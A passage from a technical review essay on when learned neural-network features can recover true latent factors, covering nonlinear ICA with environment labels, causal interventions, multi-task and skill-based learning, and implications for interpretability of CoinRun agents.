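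*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem holds even with infinitely many images, so more data doesn't help. Covering every combination of factor values doesn't help either, because independent factors already produce them all.

Locatello's team also tested whether practical methods avoid the problem. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. All six variants add a penalty meant to separate the factors. The random seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method for how well the factors were separated. Some models separated them well, but the team found no reliable way to identify these models without knowing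 the true factors. Such successes are consistent with the theorem, because real images and networks have structure that may favor the true factors. Locatello and colleagues concluded that researchers should state which structure they are relying on.

### Two environments and a rotation

The simplest example of how a second environment helps is a linear one. Suppose hue and position are independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and the renderer only rotates them by 45 degrees. It produces two measurements:

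*x*₁ = (*c* − *p*)/√2 and *x*₂ = (*c* + *p*)/√2

Their covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariance off it, is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Unrotated factors would give the same matrix, so the rotation cannot be detected from the data.

Now add a second environment in which hue has variance 4 and position still has variance 1. Each measurement has variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The covariance matrix is therefore

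[[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]]

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which the measurements vary most, (1, 1)/√2 with variance 4, and least, (1, −1)/√2 with variance 1. Projecting the measurements onto the first gives (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 = *c*, and projecting onto the second gives −*p*. With the second environment, we can therefore identify the rotation, but not the sign or order of the factors, or which of the two is hue.

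If both variances rise to 4 instead, the covariance matrix is [[4, 0], [0, 4]]. Every direction has the same variance, so the rotation still can't be identified, even though samples from the two environments are easy to tell apart.

With three factors, some can be identifiable while others are not:

| Variances in the first environment | Variances in later environments | Factors that the data isolate |
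|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 4, 1 | Both |
| 1, 1 | 4, 4 | Neither |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 1 | Only the third |
| 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 1 and then 4, 1, 1 | All three |

In the third row, the first two factors have changed by the same amount, so any rotation between them still fits. The last row adds an environment in which those two change by different amounts. Neither of the later environments could separate all three factors alone, but together they can, because no two factors change by the same amount in both.

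The argument also works when the renderer is an unknown invertible matrix *A* rather than a rotation. The two covariance matrices are then Σ₁ = *AA*ᵀ and Σ₂ = *ADA*ᵀ, where *D* is a diagonal matrix of the factors' variances in the second environment. The eigenvectors of Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = *ADA*⁻¹ are the columns of *A*. They are unique up to scale and order if no two entries of *D* are equal, so how much the variances change matters less than whether they change by different amounts.

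### The general theorem

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended this idea to renderers that can be any smooth, invertible function. Their model has *d* latent factors *s*₁, …, *s*_d and an auxiliary variable *u*, such as a label for the camera that took the image. Its main assumption is that the factors are independent once *u* is known, so that

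log *p*(*s* | *u*) = *q*₁(*s*₁, *u*) + … + *q*_d(*s*_d, *u*)

For the colored shapes, this means that among images from any one camera, a shape's hue doesn't help predict its position. The factors may still be correlated in the pooled data, for instance if one camera records mostly red shapes on the left and another records mostly blue shapes on the right.

The second assumption is sufficient variability. The vector *w*(*y*, *u*) contains the slope and curvature of each factor's log-density, *q*ᵢ′ and *q*ᵢ″, at a point *y* in the space of factors and in environment *u*, so it has 2*d* entries. At any *y*, the theorem requires 2*d* + 1 environments *u*ⱼ (*j* = 0, …, 2*d*) such that the 2*d* differences *w*(*y*, *u*ⱼ) − *w*(*y*, *u*₀) with *j* ≥ 1 are linearly independent. Two factors therefore need at least five environments. If the assumptions hold, the factors are identifiable up to their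 order and an invertible rescaling of each one, so every learned unit depends on only one factor.

The number 2*d* + 1 comes from the proof. Suppose a learned model with units *y*₁, …, *y*_d fits the data as well as the true one, and write each true factor as a function of the learned units, *v*ᵢ(*y*). The aim is to show that each *v*ᵢ depends on only one unit. Both models describe the same data, which gives

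Σᵢ ψᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *u*) = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ(*y*), *u*) − *m*(*y*)

Here ψᵢ is the learned model's term for unit *i*, and *m* does not depend on the environment. Differentiate both sides with respect to two different units, *y*ⱼ and *y*ₖ. The left side becomes zero because none of its terms contains both units. The result is

Σᵢ [*q*ᵢ″ · ∂ⱼ*v*ᵢ · ∂ₖ*v*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ′ · ∂ⱼ∂ₖ*v*ᵢ] = ∂ⱼ∂ₖ*m*

The right side is the same in every environment, so subtracting the equation for the extra environment, *u*₀, from the others removes it. This leaves 2*d* equations and 2*d* unknowns, with two unknowns for each factor. The differences are linearly independent, so every unknown must be zero. In particular, ∂ⱼ*v*ᵢ · ∂ₖ*v*ᵢ = 0, so no true factor depends on two learned units at once.

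Gaussian factors that change only in variance never meet this condition. The log-density of each factor has slope −*y*/σ² and curvature −1/σ², which always change in proportion, so each factor gives only one independent direction, and the theorem requires two. A second theorem, which Khemakhem and colleagues later strengthened, covers this case. It assumes that the environment affects each factor's log-density only through *k* adjustable parameters, and it requires *dk* + 1 environments in which those parameters vary independently. For two Gaussian factors that change only in variance, *d* is 2 and *k* is 1, so three environments are enough.

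To see how this works, let the variances of hue and position be (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) in environments 0, 1 and 2. For any image *x*,

log *p*₁(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*) = (3/8)*c*² − log 2

log *p*₂(*x*) − log *p*₀(*x*) = (3/8)*p*² − log 2

A nonlinear renderer stretches some regions of the factor space and squeezes others, which normally complicates the density of the images. This distortion is the same in every environment, so comparing an image's density in two environments cancels it and reveals *c*², however complicated the renderer is. If the variances were (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), both differences would depend only on *c*² + *p*² and could not separate hue from position.

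In this example the theorem guarantees recovery of only the squares of the factors, so a unit will track how far a shape is from the center but may not distinguish left from right. Khemakhem and colleagues proved a more serious limit: if the factors follow bell curves and only their averages change, the factors remain linearly mixed no matter how many environments there are. Rotating the factors and their averages together gives the same data in each environment. Even with data from a thousand cameras, the units would stay mixed if the cameras differed only in their average hues and positions.

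These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. The linear example needed only two environments because linearity already ruled out most of the alternatives. When a dataset fails the conditions, its factors may still be identifiable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Learning by telling environments apart

The theorem compares densities, which nobody knows for real images. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner avoid having to estimate them by training a classifier. They pair each image with its environment label, then make a second dataset by shuffling the labels. A network learns to tell real pairs from shuffled ones using a score of the form

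*r*(*x*, *u*) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(*h*ᵢ(*x*), *u*)

where *h*₁, …, *h*_d are the units of a hidden layer. With unlimited data and perfect training, the score equals log *p*(*x* | *u*) − log *p*(*x*), in which the effect of the renderer cancels as before. The hidden units then recover the factors. This is contrastive training, in which a network learns by distinguishing real examples from altered ones. The form of the score is essential, because each unit must affect it through a separate term.

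They tested the method on 65,536 data points generated by mixing five synthetic factors with a random three-layer network. The method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning, an earlier method that divides a recording into segments and trains a network to predict which segment each data point came from.

Khemakhem and colleagues used a VAE instead, and let the distribution of its latent factors depend on the environment. On synthetic data with five factors and 40 environments of 1,000 samples each, the learned factors had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed to separate factors did not use the environment labels in this way, and they failed to recover the true factors. This is good evidence that the labels matter, although the researchers generated the data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

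In another of their experiments, they gave one measurement an average that changed a great deal between segments, so a network could recognize the segment from that measurement alone. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but did not recover the factors. The VAE, which had to model the whole distribution, did not have this problem. The classifier's shortcut resembles the memorization in CoinRun agents trained on few levels. Environments that differ in an obvious way may therefore be worse for contrastive training than ones that differ subtly.

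Both methods need to know which environment each image came from. If someone pools the images and discards the environment labels, the data have a single distribution and the impossibility results apply again. Labels computed from the images cannot replace these labels. For example, if we label images by whether *c* + *p* is positive, a low hue implies a high position among the positive images, so the factors are no longer independent given the label. A class label, an accompanying sound or the previous frame of a video can serve as the auxiliary variable if it meets the conditions. Other researchers have used tasks and an agent's skills.

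The published version of the VAE paper also claimed that the theorem covered discrete data. That claim was later withdrawn because of an error in the proof, though the experiments suggest that identifiability is possible for discrete data too.

### When factors influence each other

Factors are often not independent within each environment. Suppose a red lamp stands at the left of the scene, so that shapes further left look redder. Position then influences hue, and the two are correlated in every environment. If hue is *c* = −*bp* + *e*, where *p* is position and *e* is the part of hue that position doesn't explain, then the independent quantities are *p* and *e*. A method that looks for independent factors may recover these two, giving a unit that responds to shapes redder than expected for their position. Such a unit is identifiable but harder to describe than one that responds to red.

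Recovering *e* is useful for some purposes. Khemakhem and colleagues applied their method to fMRI recordings of the hippocampus and used the recovered quantities to infer which brain regions influence which. Two of the inferred links conflicted with known anatomy, though indirect influence could explain both. The same analysis with time-contrastive learning gave incorrect links that indirect influence could not explain.

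Causal representation learning aims to recover the factors themselves and the influences among them, often using interventions as its environments. A perfect intervention on a factor replaces whatever normally determines it, for instance by painting each shape a random color that the lamp cannot alter. This breaks the link between hue and position, whereas intervening on position preserves it, because the lamp still makes shapes on the left look redder. The difference reveals the direction of influence, which a correlation alone does not.

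*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each factor is enough to identify two factors, apart from some exceptional cases. For more factors, two different perfect interventions on each guarantee identifiability, so five factors would need ten interventional environments. That is about as many as the 2*d* + 1 environments the ICA theorem requires, but each must be a perfect intervention on one factor. The learner does not need to know which factor an intervention targets. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, focus on recovering the graph of influences. They need at most one intervention per hidden factor and do not assume the number of factors is known.

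Such data are scarce. Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their review that large public datasets from the internet tend to be generic, so methods that use them cannot rely much on specific interventions.

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, relax independence without requiring interventions. They allow any dependence among the factors, as long as it comes from a part of the distribution that all the environments share and each environment reweights the factors separately:

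*p*(*s* | *u*) = μ(*s*) · exp(Σᵢ *T*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) · λᵢ(*u*) − Γ(*u*))

The shared part μ can link hue and position in any way, because it cancels in the difference between two log-densities. A camera that saves red shapes twice as often as blue ones, regardless of position, would produce a suitable environment. A brighter lamp or repainted shapes would not, because either would change the link between hue and position. *ICE-BeeM* and the theorems about interventions therefore cover different kinds of variation, and a dataset can have plenty of one and none of the other.

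*ICE-BeeM* also shows that a network's design can help make features identifiable. Its more basic theorem shows that features are unique up to a linear map under a condition much like the diversity condition for language models, with environments in place of tokens. Requiring the features to be non-negative and to cover the full range of non-negative values removes the remaining mixing because, loosely speaking, any rotation would make some features negative.

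### Identification without environment labels

The order of observations in time can replace labels. If hue and position change independently in a video, the hue in one frame is independent of the position in every frame. Each time lag therefore adds a constraint that a wrong pair of factors would have to satisfy. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe theorems that identify the factors when each one depends strongly enough on its own past and that dependence is not too close to Gaussian. If a scene stays in one condition for a while before switching to another, a hidden Markov model can also infer the unlabeled conditions from the sequence.

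Another approach is to restrict the renderer. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that, under some other assumptions, two factors are unique up to a rotation if the renderer is a conformal map, meaning that it preserves angles locally. Such restrictions can easily exclude too many renderers. With three or more factors, the only smooth conformal maps are a small family called Möbius transformations, and if the renderer must also preserve lengths locally, it has to be linear apart from a shift. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker restrictions that still permit realistic renderers.

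One of these is sparse mixing, in which each measurement depends on only a few factors. *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires that, for every factor, some set of measurements has only that factor in common. Suppose one measurement depends on factors 1 and 2, another on 2 and 3, and a third on 1 and 3. The first and third share only factor 1, the first and second only factor 2, and the second and third only factor 3, so the condition holds even though every measurement depends on two factors. The factors must also be independent, and the learned model must be at least as sparse as the true one.

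Sparse mixing is more plausible for medical tests than for images. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a heart condition might affect blood pressure and heart rate while a metabolic one affects glucose and cholesterol, and that researchers can add measurements if the existing ones don't meet the condition. In the colored-shapes images, every pixel that a shape can reach depends on both hue and position, so no set of pixels has only hue in common. Adding more pixels of the same sort would not change that. Sparse mixing requires variety in how the factors affect the measurements, which a more varied collection of images does not provide.

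### From theorems to finite data

All the main theorems above assume unlimited data, and the training methods assume the network reaches the best possible solution. The standard results also compare models with the same number of factors, so they assume that number is right. Zheng and colleagues point out that no continuous function can map several dimensions to fewer without sending different points to the same place. A network with too few units must therefore lose information or be discontinuous.

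The assumption of an invertible renderer fails whenever an image omits information about a factor. For example, no encoder can recover the position of a black shape on a black background from the image. Random noise is less of a problem if it is added to the measurements independently of the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues allow such noise, although an encoder can then recover at best a probability distribution over the factors.

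Zheng and colleagues allow more general noise, which can take any form, depend on the factors and make the mixing impossible to invert. But they need three groups of measurements that are independent of one another once the factors are known, such as three cameras whose errors are unrelated. Different values of the factors must also produce different distributions of measurements. To isolate individual factors, they also require either sparse mixing or an auxiliary variable with the usual 2*d* + 1 values. Allowing for noise therefore makes the requirements on the measurements stricter and doesn't reduce how much the environments must vary.

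They applied their method to economic growth, treating true GDP growth as a latent factor and estimating it from sources such as Google searches and the brightness of lights at night. They consider the result more informative than official figures. They may be right, but nobody knows the true values, so the application can't confirm that the method found the right factor. Most of the assumptions can't be tested directly either, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

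Much less is known about how much data these methods need. Reizinger and colleagues, in their paper on self-supervised learning, describe finite-sample analysis as almost entirely missing from identifiability theory. One exception they name is *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, a 2022 paper by Lyu and Fu. Yuwen Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims a sharper result. According to this paper, the number of samples *N* needed to bring the error down to ε with probability 1 − δ is proportional to

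(*d* + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ)

The error is 1 minus the mean correlation between learned and true factors, and Δ measures how diverse the environments are. If the formula were right, doubling the diversity would halve the data required.

The paper defines diversity, Δ, as the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how different two distributions are) between any two environments, and treats any positive value as sufficient for identifiability. In the covariance example, an environment with variances 4 and 1 reveals the rotation and gives Δ ≈ 0.32, while one with variances 4 and 4 reveals nothing about the rotation but gives Δ ≈ 0.64. Identifiability requires the factors to change differently from one another, which Δ does not measure, so the formula cannot hold in general as stated.

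The paper's experiments are also hard to reconcile with its formula. According to the formula, increasing the number of samples from 500 to 10,000 should have cut the error by more than three quarters. In 15 training configurations, the error stayed roughly flat or rose, and in the best of them the fitted trend implies a reduction of less than half a percent. In one experiment, 5,000 samples were enough to reach an error of 0.10 with ten factors and Δ = 1. In another with the same number of samples, number of factors and Δ, the error was never below 0.53, and it increased with longer training, from 0.53 after 1,000 steps to 0.65 after 20,000.

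Jiang attributes the flat trend to optimization, arguing that ordinary training does not find the solution the theory describes. When the network started near the true solution, the error did fall as the data increased, from 0.58 to 0.51, which partly supports this explanation. But 0.51 is still a large error for a network that started near the solution, which suggests that the training objective, the network or the data may have other problems.

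## Many tasks and many skills as sources of variation

A second environment can make it possible to detect a rotation that is undetectable in one, but suitable environments are often hard to find. Varied targets can supply some of the same information. Suppose a set of colored-shapes images comes with labels for several questions about hue and position. A network that answers all of them well has to keep track of both factors, even though the distribution of images never changes. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility results, which concern networks that learn from images alone. Requiring an agent to behave in many distinguishable ways can have a similar effect.

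### Finding a point from yes-or-no answers

Vafidis and colleagues study a network that receives several noisy observations of the same object and answers *N* yes-or-no questions about it. Let the object be a shape with hue *c* and position *p*, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and write *x* = (*c*, *p*). For each observation, random noise with standard deviation σ shifts both values, and a renderer turns the shifted values into an image. The renderer can be any function that maps different inputs to different images. Question *i* asks whether *w*ᵢ · *x* is above a threshold *b*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is a direction vector of length 1.

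Their theorem concerns an optimal network, meaning one whose answers are the correct probabilities given everything it has seen. After *t* looks, the best estimate of *x* is the average μ of the shifted values, with a standard error of σ/√*t* in every direction. The correct answer to question *i* is then

*Y*ᵢ = Φ(*k*ᵢ√*t*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve and *k*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · μ − *b*ᵢ is the signed distance from the estimate to the question's boundary. Solving for the distance gives *k*ᵢ = (σ/√*t*) Φ⁻¹(*Y*ᵢ). The network's confidence therefore reveals how far the estimate is from the boundary, as well as which side it is on.

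Suppose σ = 0.2 and the network gets a single look. If it outputs 0.84 for "Is *c* above 0?" and 0.50 for "Is *p* above 0?", the distances are 0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 0.2 and 0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.50) = 0, which puts the estimate at about (0.2, 0). With the hue question alone, an output of 0.84 would place the estimate on the line *c* = 0.2 but leave *p* undetermined. The two outputs together also determine the correct answer to any other question of this kind, such as 0.76 for "Is *c* + *p* above 0?"

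The same calculation works for *D* latent factors if the questions' directions span all *D* dimensions, which requires at least *D* questions. The network computes its answers from its internal state, so that state must contain the estimate.

The original images also contain the estimate, so the stronger part of the theorem is that a linear probe can recover it. Networks like these usually compute a score *z* for each question and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). This function has almost the same shape as Φ(0.59*z*), so the inverse of Φ nearly undoes it, and the distance is roughly 0.59σ/√*t* times the score. In the example, an answer of 0.84 corresponds to a score of 1.66 and a distance of 0.195, close to the exact value of 0.199.

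The approximation becomes inaccurate when the network is very confident. After 20 looks, a shape with a hue of 0.3 is 6.7 standard errors from the boundary at 0, and the ideal score is about 25. The linear formula then estimates its hue as 0.67, outside the possible range. A confident, optimal network must still encode the estimate, but a linear probe may read it inaccurately. Whether real networks encode it linearly is therefore partly an empirical question.

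The theorem also shows that the directions a probe uses to read the two factors become perpendicular when the questions greatly outnumber the factors and have random directions. With only "Is *c* above 0?" and "Is *c* + *p* above 0?", the directions that read hue and position from the scores are about 125 degrees apart. Dozens of questions at random angles would bring them close to 90 degrees apart, but a thousand questions that were all close to "Is *c* + *p* above 0?" would not.

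Factors can have perpendicular directions without each having its own unit, in which case they are recovered only up to a rotation. Vafidis and colleagues call such a representation disentangled and argue that there is nothing special about one neuron encoding one factor. In their trained networks, units typically responded to both factors.

### What noise contributes

Without noise, an optimal network would answer every question with 0 or 1. A shape barely redder than the midpoint would get the same answer as a bright red one, so the answers would show which side of each boundary a shape is on but not how far it is from the boundary. Noise makes the network less certain about shapes near a boundary, and the theorem relies on this uncertainty.

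Vafidis and colleagues found that a recurrent network trained without noise did not develop the two-dimensional internal map that noisy training produced. More noise in training also helped the probes generalize, even though the networks' own accuracy fell to the low 90s. Training on three questions with extra noise worked about as well as training on 12 with the usual amount.

The noise has to act on the shape's hue and position before rendering. Camera grain, which is added to the image afterward, is different because it can make the image of one shape resemble that of a very different one. A small amount of grain may be harmless, depending on how strongly the renderer distorts the space of shapes.

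Noise may matter more for the proof than for the result, since Johnston and Fusi (2023) got similar representations without it in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. They scrambled five latent factors into a high-dimensional input and trained networks to report which side of several random boundaries the factors lay on. With one task, the layer before the output collapsed to the single dimension the task required, and a second task added a second dimension. With at least as many tasks as factors, a linear classifier trained on one half of the factor space also worked on the other half, which it had not done on the scrambled input. An optimal network could have ignored distances to the boundaries here, so something else about the training or the architecture probably favored the more orderly solution.

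### Recurrent networks and transformers

Vafidis and colleagues tested their theorem mainly on recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every look. The networks had 64 units and received 20 looks at two factors, which a fixed random network had scrambled. After training, the researchers froze each network and fitted a linear probe to predict the factors, using examples from three of the four quadrants. In the fourth quadrant, the probe explained a median of 96% of the variance, compared with 97% when it was fitted on all four. Noise limits any method to about 98%.

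The networks had trained on all four quadrants, so only the probe was new to the fourth. The result shows that the networks laid out the factor space evenly, and a separate experiment tested whether they could do so when their own training data had gaps. The researchers trained networks on 24 questions with strongly correlated factors, then tested the probes on factors spread evenly over the whole space. Performance was very good up to a correlation of 0.97 but dropped sharply at 1. Varied questions can therefore compensate when two factors rarely vary separately in the images, but not when they never do. If hue and position always rise and fall together, questions about one have the same answers as questions about the other.

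The team also trained one-layer transformers, with the architecture of the early language model GPT-2, from scratch on the same problem. With two factors, the transformers did very well with only two questions, and their directions for the factors were already nearly perpendicular. Recurrent networks needed many more questions to reach that angle. With more factors, both types of network did badly when there were fewer questions than factors. Transformers were almost perfect once the numbers were equal, while recurrent networks often improved more gradually. The condition on the number of tasks therefore largely held, but the same tasks produced differently arranged features in different architectures.

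Whether the network has to answer the questions together also matters. In another experiment, a recurrent network learned to answer two questions, "Is *c* above *p*?" and "Is *c* + *p* above 0?", but answered only one per trial, and a cue indicated which. It developed a separate mechanism for each cue in different regions of its state space, one apparently tracking the difference and the other the sum. Neither mechanism kept both factors, and a probe could not recover them. Two tasks were enough, since their directions span the space, but the theorem did not apply because the network never had to give both answers about the same input.

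All of these inputs were artificial lists of numbers, but Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, used three datasets of images with known factors. They created ten tasks for each dataset by passing the true factors through random networks and using the outputs as targets. All ten tasks shared one encoder, and each had its own output network. On four standard measures of disentanglement, these encoders nearly always scored higher than untrained encoders or ones trained on a single task. Replacing the ten output networks with one shared network lowered the scores, though they remained above those for single tasks, so the design of the network also contributed. The targets were nonlinear functions of the factors, which the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues does not cover, so the benefit of multiple tasks does not seem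 to depend on the theorem's exact assumptions.

### Giving each factor its own unit

Learning one unit per factor requires more structure in the tasks. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each task depends on only a few factors and that different tasks depend on different ones. The network has a shared encoder and a linear predictor for each task. If the tasks vary enough for their weights to span the factor space, an encoder that allows a perfect fit to every task recovers the factors up to an invertible linear map. Variety alone guarantees no more than this. The guarantee of one unit per factor comes from also limiting how many units each predictor can use.

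Suppose the learned units are the mixtures *c* + *p* and *c* + 2*p*, and one task depends only on hue. A predictor for that task needs both units, whereas it would need only one if the units were *c* and *p*. Limiting each predictor to as many units as its task has relevant factors therefore rules out the mixed encoder, which could not fit the hue task with one unit.

For every factor, the tasks that don't depend on it must together depend on all the others. If the factors are hue and position, at least one task must depend only on hue and another only on position. The tasks' weights must also vary continuously, so a few fixed tasks are not enough. Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate the problem with three factors and three tasks, which depend on *s*₁ + *s*₂, *s*₁ + *s*₃ and *s*₂ + *s*₃. A network could use one unit to represent each sum. Each predictor would then need one unit instead of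 the two it would need with the true factors, but each unit would mix two factors. Adding tasks that combine the same factors in other proportions, such as *s*₁ + 3*s*₂, rules out this solution.

Unlike most theorems about environments, this one allows the factors to be correlated in any way that leaves enough variation to tell them apart. It assumes infinitely many tasks and a known limit on how many factors they use. The experiments replaced this limit with a sparsity penalty on the predictors' weights. They used 3D Shapes, a dataset of rendered scenes, with artificial tasks that each used some of the true factors. With a suitable penalty, the learned units matched the factors well even when the factors were strongly correlated. Training without the penalty and then applying linear ICA did much worse under strong correlation, as expected, because ICA assumes the factors are independent.

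Correlated factors can inflate the mean correlation, the score used here, but the large gap between the two methods suggests that the score was still informative. Choosing the strength of the penalty is a harder problem, which Lachapelle and colleagues left unsolved. Researchers can't choose it by accuracy on held-out data, because mixed and unmixed encoders can predict equally well.

### Skills that an observer could tell apart

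An agent can also create its own variation. Reizinger and colleagues give the example of a robot that explores a maze with only a camera and needs to learn where it is. They analyze Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), a 2024 method that trains agents without any external reward. In CSF, a skill is a random direction *z*, a vector of length 1 in the feature space. The policy π(*a* | *o*, *z*) chooses an action *a* based on the current observation *o* and the skill. An encoder φ turns each observation into features, and a critic uses two consecutive observations, *o* and *o*′, to infer which skill the agent was using:

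*q*(*z* | *o*, *o*′) ∝ *p*(*z*) · exp[(φ(*o*′) − φ(*o*)) · *z*]

The inner product in the exponent is large when the features have moved in the direction *z*, and it is also the agent's reward. So the critic's training favors features in which different skills produce different movements, while the policy learns to make those movements easier to tell apart. The agent uses one skill at a time, but the encoder never receives the skill as an input, so it can't develop a separate representation for each skill. The recurrent network with cues, in contrast, did develop a separate representation for each question.

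Under certain assumptions, the encoder must recover the true state *s*, such as the robot's location and orientation, up to a linear map. The main assumption is that the change in state, *s*′ − *s*, has a probability proportional to exp[κ*z* · (*s*′ − *s*)]. This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve on a sphere. It means that changes cluster around the direction of the skill, more tightly for larger κ. An ideal critic has to match the true odds between any two skills *z*₁ and *z*₂, so

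(φ(*o*′) − φ(*o*)) · (*z*₁ − *z*₂) = κ(*s*′ − *s*) · (*z*₁ − *z*₂)

If the differences between skills span the whole space, the change in features must be proportional to the change in state. As with environments, comparing skills works because whatever they share cancels out. The theorem Reizinger and colleagues use comes from a setting where the network also learns the vectors *z*, and it guarantees only a linear map. The features could also be shifted by a constant, since the critic depends only on their differences.

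A state with *d* dimensions requires at least *d* + 1 skills, because the differences between *d* skills span at most *d* − 1 dimensions. Different states must also produce different observations, and training has to reach the best possible critic. These assumptions resemble those of other identifiability theorems. The theorem also assumes that every step changes the state by the same amount and that, over all skills, changes in every direction are equally common. These two assumptions are harder to accept, because a robot with limited joints is unlikely to move like this.

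The assumptions are also hard to reconcile. One requires an ideal observer to infer the skill with certainty from a single change of state, but another uses a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which gives every direction some probability under every skill. Reizinger and colleagues support the distributional assumptions with earlier measurements of CSF agents. Because those measurements are of the learned features rather than the true states, they are good evidence for the assumptions only if the features already track the states.

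Under the theory, random behavior does not count as diverse, even if the agent visits many places. A maximum-entropy policy chooses every action with equal probability, whatever the skill. An observer could learn nothing about the skill from the agent's actions, and the average movement would be the same for every skill, so it could not follow every skill's direction. This argument does not rule out a small bonus for randomness, which would leave the agent's actions partly dependent on its skill.

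Reizinger and colleagues tested CSF on simulated robots whose true states are known. For three robots, the encoder received the states directly, and a linear map from the features to the states fitted well. This is limited evidence, because an encoder that copied its input would have scored perfectly, and the researchers had added shortcut connections to the encoder to help with identifiability. For the fourth, a four-legged robot, the encoder received only pixels. The features still had a high R² with the true state, but the fit was more moderate for changes in features, which the theorem addresses most directly.

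They also varied the number of skills for Ant, another four-legged simulated robot. Some agents trained with a small set of skills fixed at the start, and others with new random skills throughout training. Using too few skills lowered R², as the theory predicts, and also lowered transfer. They measured transfer as the highest score on a separate task among runs of the agent's skills.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect that the theorem describes, because agents with few skills also visited fewer states, and that alone may have made their features worse. Lower transfer is also unsurprising when an agent has fewer distinct skills from which to pick the best. In a related experiment, features with too few dimensions to represent the full state had a low R² but still supported good transfer, so an agent can do well on new tasks without identifying the whole state.

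### Many levels but one task

The CoinRun agents were trained on different numbers of levels but always on the same task, so the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues can't directly explain why raters found more features interpretable when there were more levels. The number of levels could still matter indirectly. The theorem assumes correct answers over the whole distribution of inputs, and an agent that has memorized 100 levels does poorly on new ones. Training on more levels brings an agent closer to meeting that assumption, but what the theorem then implies depends on the range of tasks.

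These results imply little about CoinRun. The value function outputs one number, and a low value could mean that a buzzsaw is near or that the agent is about to fall into lava. The policy outputs probabilities for nine button presses, eight of which can vary independently. Even if all these outputs were linear functions of the underlying variables, which they need not be, they could determine at most nine dimensions, and a level can contain more than nine objects. Success also depends on nearly everything in the agent's path, so the task is far from the sparse kind that Lachapelle and colleagues require.

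The readable features in Hilton's agent do not contradict any of this, because the theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The collapse that Johnston and Fusi observed with a single task can also be reconciled with the agent's separate features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies, because they measured it in the layer just before the output, and Hilton's team found the features in an earlier layer. To estimate its chance of success, a network probably has to locate several kinds of obstacle first, and these intermediate steps may act somewhat like separate tasks. This is a guess, because the theorems do not cover intermediate steps. Johnston and Fusi also trained networks by reinforcement learning and got similarly orderly representations, but those networks had several tasks.

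The theory is more informative about the coin and the wall. When the two always appear together, "reach the wall" has the same solution as "reach the coin", so adding such tasks does not separate them. The recurrent networks had the same problem when their factors were perfectly correlated, but they recovered when the correlation was 0.97. Similarly, CoinRun agents improved when the coin moved in only 2% of levels. The parallel is loose because 24 questions helped the recurrent networks, and the CoinRun result concerns behavior rather than features.

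The result of Reizinger and colleagues applies even less directly to a CoinRun agent, which receives no skill as input and isn't trained with a critic that has to infer one. The level also varies, but nothing in the training requires the network to identify it, and an agent that did so could use the information to memorize. A more direct test would vary levels and goals separately, training some agents to collect the coin and others to pursue several goals, on both few and many levels. If features became readable with many goals on few levels, variety in tasks could replace variety in what the agent sees. Finding readable features only with many levels would support the explanation based on memorization.

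## The case that optimization and architecture matter more than data

Varying the levels or the goals changes only the training data. Training compares a network's outputs with the right answers, so the data affect the network through its outputs. But two networks with the same outputs can be very different inside. Some researchers therefore expect the interpretability of a network's features to depend more on the optimizer and the architecture than on the data.

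Lehman and Stanley use *y* = |*x*| as a small example in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) = |*x*|. One network might compute *k*(ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)) with *k* = 1, and another *a* ReLU(*x*) + *b* ReLU(−*x*) with *a* = *b* = 1. Their outputs agree for every *x*, so no dataset could favor one over the other. But the second network stores the slope in two places, so raising *a* changes only the right arm of the V, while raising *k* in the first network makes both arms steeper.

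More varied data can settle other questions about this function. For example, |*x*| is identical between −1 and 1 to a triangle wave that turns back down at 1, and a data point at *x* = 1.5 would tell them apart. But no data point can distinguish the network with one slope weight from the network with two. Diversity may still matter here, but only by influencing which of the two networks training produces.

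The difference shows up when training continues. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly fine-tuned networks toward a new slope and back, using only positive inputs, then tested them on negative inputs. Networks they had built by hand with a shared slope forgot much less than networks that had learned the function from scratch, as long as the new slope was close to the old one.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

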